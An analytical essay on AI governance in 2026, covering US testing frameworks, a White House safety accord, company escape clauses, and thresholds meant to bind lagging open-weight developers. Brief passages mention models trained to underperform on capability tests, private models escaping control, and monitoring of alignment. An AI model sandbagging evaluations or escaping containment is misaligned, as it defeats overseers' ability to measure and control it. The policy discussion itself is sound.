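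Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that only makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would submit them for testing. That probably means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might fall outside. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also report that open-weight models would be exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) says these models might still face review if they make a breakthrough in capability. Developers that haven't seen the framework can't easily prepare for it, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies without a briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

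Even without the exemption, the framework would not cover most followers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, which makes the standard "a moving relative benchmark". GLM-5.3 could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, but leaders had released stronger models by the time Z.ai published it, so it might not have counted as state of the art even if it had been closed and American. A follower that stays five months behind would never meet this standard, however dangerous its models became, unless the leaders stopped and it caught up.

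This design makes sense for examining new abilities when they first appear. It does little to stop existing ones from spreading.

The framework is also less voluntary than its name suggests. The executive order behind it, signed on 2 June, said that it imposed no mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. Such pressure works only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

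### The White House Accord and state laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence reaches slightly further. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. The signatories agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor check these controls, and a board committee oversees the arrangement.

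Meta and Nvidia, which signed the accord, publish model weights, so it covers some developers whose open-weight models the testing framework exempts. Amazon, Moonshot and Z.ai did not sign. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding, and none of its four layers of control limits how fast developers may advance. It could make leading developers' restraint easier to check, but by itself it commits them to little restraint.

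US states have mostly chosen to regulate large companies. New York's RAISE Act will require developers of large frontier models to publish safety frameworks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A revenue test exempts startups and universities, but it is a poor guide to danger because a developer that gives its best model away may earn very little from it.

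### Clauses that release leaders if others do not follow

Leading companies have also cited followers in their own safety policies as a reason to relax their commitments. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

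The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives the reasoning in more detail. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it weakened the promise in anticipation.

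The policy now makes Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case for safety, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
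| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too |

The situation in the last row is the one that worries people who want to bind followers. It is also where Anthropic promises least.

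Suppose Anthropic considers three months a significant lead. If it stops when its nearest competitor is four months behind and advancing at full pace, the promise lapses after one month, or after five if the competitor is eight months behind. The clause can therefore end a leader's restraint while its nearest competitor is still months behind.

The first promise probably binds Anthropic very little now, because the leading US companies are so closely matched that Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence of a long lead. A pact among the leaders could deal with that problem, but only until a follower came close to catching up.

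"Highly capable" also has a narrow meaning here. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have doubled in speed for reasons probably connected with automated research. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, which is near that threshold, but the plausible range was wide. A model that was merely very good at hacking would not trigger the promise. Some of Anthropic's other commitments are unconditional, including one to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

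Escape clauses differ in what they require of a company that is unsure about its rivals. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company commit not to advance faster than it safely can, unless keeping the promise would make it fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". An unsure company would therefore have to keep waiting, whereas Anthropic's rule requires a company to wait only if it has clear evidence that its rivals are far behind. Forethought's version would hold leaders back for longer, since companies seldom know exactly what their competitors are building.

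OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, added that OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

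The publication of GLM-5.3 might trigger this clause if OpenAI counts Z.ai as a frontier developer. The condition about overall risk concerns only marginal risk, so it gets easier to meet as other developers become more careless. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it was rewriting the document, so the clause may have changed.

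These clauses are good evidence that leaders don't expect to hold back for long if others catch up, but weaker evidence that they couldn't. A company that wants to keep selling its best models has a strong incentive to describe its restraint as futile, and Anthropic later delayed a training run by at least six weeks with competitors close behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who had long written about such "if-then" commitments, gives a more charitable explanation. It says that the commitments were always meant to lead to government policy and that the earlier writing generally discussed escape clauses too. If so, the voluntary promises were partly a draft of rules for every developer.

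### Proposals that would reach every developer

The mandatory tests in the Anthropic statement would apply to every developer of a sufficiently capable model and cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Anthropic wants the tests to determine whether open-weight models do worse, rather than assuming that they will. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would be in its own interest.

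Testing alone doesn't restrain anyone. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that mandatory reviews need a ban on models that fail them, and that compliance should be a condition of selling in the United States for foreign and domestic developers alike. That condition could influence a company that wants American customers, but it gives much less leverage over one that publishes its weights mainly for prestige or builds models for its own government.

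The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Under this agreement, a coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Meta used nearly 40 times as much to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so the ban would stop many followers as well as leaders from training new models at their present scale. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better algorithms could otherwise make the limit on computing power ineffective.

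Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be enough if countries implemented it today, but they admit that the political will to do so does not exist. Their draft shows how much enforcement it takes to bind developers when no one knows which will catch up next.

The table compares the main texts:

| Text | Whom it binds | What triggers it | If an unbound developer catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
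| Employees' letter | Nobody yet | Nothing specified | The proposed tools are meant for international use |
| Amodei's three steps | Anthropic now, then frontier companies in democracies, then other countries | Being a frontier company | Governments try to reach an agreement with its country |
| Amodei's five principles | Frontier companies under US law | Being a frontier company | US policy relies on chip controls to keep foreign developers behind |
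| OpenAI's limits | Companies that agree to them | A model reaches the current limit | It can pass the limit unless it joins |
| US voluntary framework | Makers of closed US models | State-of-the-art hacking ability | An open-weight model is exempt, at least at first |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Training and deploying frontier models | It has no duty to sign |
| RAISE Act | Developers of large frontier models | Annual revenue over $500 million | The duty to publish a framework starts if its revenue is high enough |
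| Anthropic statement | Every developer | A sufficiently capable model | It takes the same tests |
| Draft international agreement | Every developer in participating countries | The scale of training, and some kinds of research | Chip tracking should prevent this |

### The case against binding followers

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 prompted calls in Washington for action against Chinese models, and the industry responded with a letter defending open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed it, and that Google and OpenAI did too after first abstaining. Anthropic did not sign, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, agreed with the signatories that open weights help competition and give customers more control, and he called models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He disputed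 their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

The economic objection is strong against a general ban on open-weight releases, because businesses can adapt open-weight models to their needs and run them on their own computers, and researchers can examine how the models work. Just Security criticised a proposal to restrict American developers' open-weight releases as more coercion from a government that has neglected research funding and immigration. But a rule covering only the most capable models would preserve most of these benefits, at least until ordinary developers could afford to build models above the threshold.

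Exempting open-weight models has a drawback too. MacCarthy points out that Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the model involved in the company's testing accident. Publishing a model makes its faults harder to correct, so it seems a poor reason to excuse the model from review. The exemption would also let a developer avoid review by choosing to publish.

Some critics reply that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. But a review can measure what the model can do without them, and the last chance to act on the result is before publication. MacCarthy answers instead that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by distilling or retraining them. That comparison is unconvincing because the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and block the account.

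Enforcement is harder. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from hosting sites or run them on large cloud companies' servers, which US law can reach, and that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where they would not attract ordinary users.

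This probably works against casual misuse, but it would do less against a criminal group with its own computers. If a rule persuaded Chinese developers to keep their best models private, fewer attackers would have them, but outsiders would also know less about what Chinese companies and the Chinese government could do. The British and American institutes could measure GLM-5.2's capabilities because Z.ai had published it. The trade-off looks good for biological weapons, where wide access is the main danger, but worse for loss of control, because a private model can still escape.

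Critics also suspect the motives of companies that call for restraint. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that is ahead keeps its lead if the order of the race is frozen. But Karpf also thinks an unregulated race is a recipe for the worst outcomes, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. That is a reason for someone other than the leaders to write the rules, but it doesn't show that followers should be exempt.

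Giving the job to a government concentrates power in a different place. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly block one company's model and approve a competitor's. It wants Congress to require disclosure, court review and possibly a power to override such decisions. The AI Futures Project thinks some rules are easier to abuse than others. A limit on the share of computing power that companies spend on capability research would apply equally to all of them, and outsiders could recognise a violation fairly easily. A limit on "risk" depends on assessors' judgement, and their bias would be hard to prove. This is a reason to prefer simple, published thresholds to case-by-case approval, especially if the rule also covers smaller companies with less influence in Washington.

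### When a fixed threshold must be in force

A fixed capability threshold avoids some of these problems, because followers have no obligations until they approach it. It still has a deadline. Take the lag, *L*, and the share of its pace that a follower keeps, *s*, from the catch-up formula. Suppose the leaders have gone *m* months' worth of progress past the threshold, and open-weight models must stop *b* months' worth below it as a safety margin. The rule must then bind the follower within

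(*L* − *m* − *b*) / *s*

months of the leaders' stop. These are some results, in months:

| Where the leaders stop | 4-month lag, full pace | 4-month lag, half pace | 8-month lag, full pace | 8-month lag, half pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold, with no margin | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| At the threshold, with a 2-month margin | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 months past the threshold, with a 2-month margin | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

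If the follower is four months behind, a modest margin and a slight delay by the leaders use up all the time available, so the rule must already be in force when the leaders stop. If the rule covers training as well as release, it must take effect even earlier, before the follower begins the training run that would cross the threshold.

Governments have struggled to meet even the easier deadlines. The White House took almost four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview to finish its framework. That was quick for a government, but the framework was voluntary and mainly concerned three companies. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 within weeks of the framework's completion, so even a framework that covered Chinese open-weight models would have arrived only just in time. An international agreement would take longer to negotiate.

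The threshold also needs a measure. Computing power is attractive because a regulator can check it before a model exists, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* ranks it among the best current ways to identify models that need more scrutiny. But the computing power needed for a given ability falls over time. If it falls to a third each year, a developer four months behind the leader needs about 69% of what the leader used, and one eight months behind needs about 48%. A limit set at the leader's figure would miss both. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would cover more developers.

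Testing ability directly avoids this problem but creates others. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July 2026, and admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". Two companies that defined the threshold differently could each sincerely claim to be below it. A developer might also train its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model on the tested tasks and searching the company's records, but a follower abroad may refuse them the access they need.

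The worst weakness is that a developer outside the agreement may cross the threshold first. For misuse, the threshold protects society only until the nearest outsider reaches it, however many developers behind that outsider have signed. In early December 2026, Moonshot's best open-weight model was about 12 weeks ahead of Amazon's. If both kept their pace, binding Moonshot alone would gain those 12 weeks, but binding Amazon alone would gain no time because Moonshot would still cross first. US law can reach Amazon more easily than Moonshot, but binding Amazon becomes useful only once Moonshot has agreed.

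An agreement should therefore specify in advance what happens if an outsider crosses its limits. The AI Futures Project would let the US relax its limits if China accelerated. Relaxing them is reasonable for some obligations, since there is less reason to keep an ability from defenders once attackers can download it. But an outsider's release does not make the leaders' own models easier to control, so limits on training much stronger models and rules for containing them during tests would still have a purpose.
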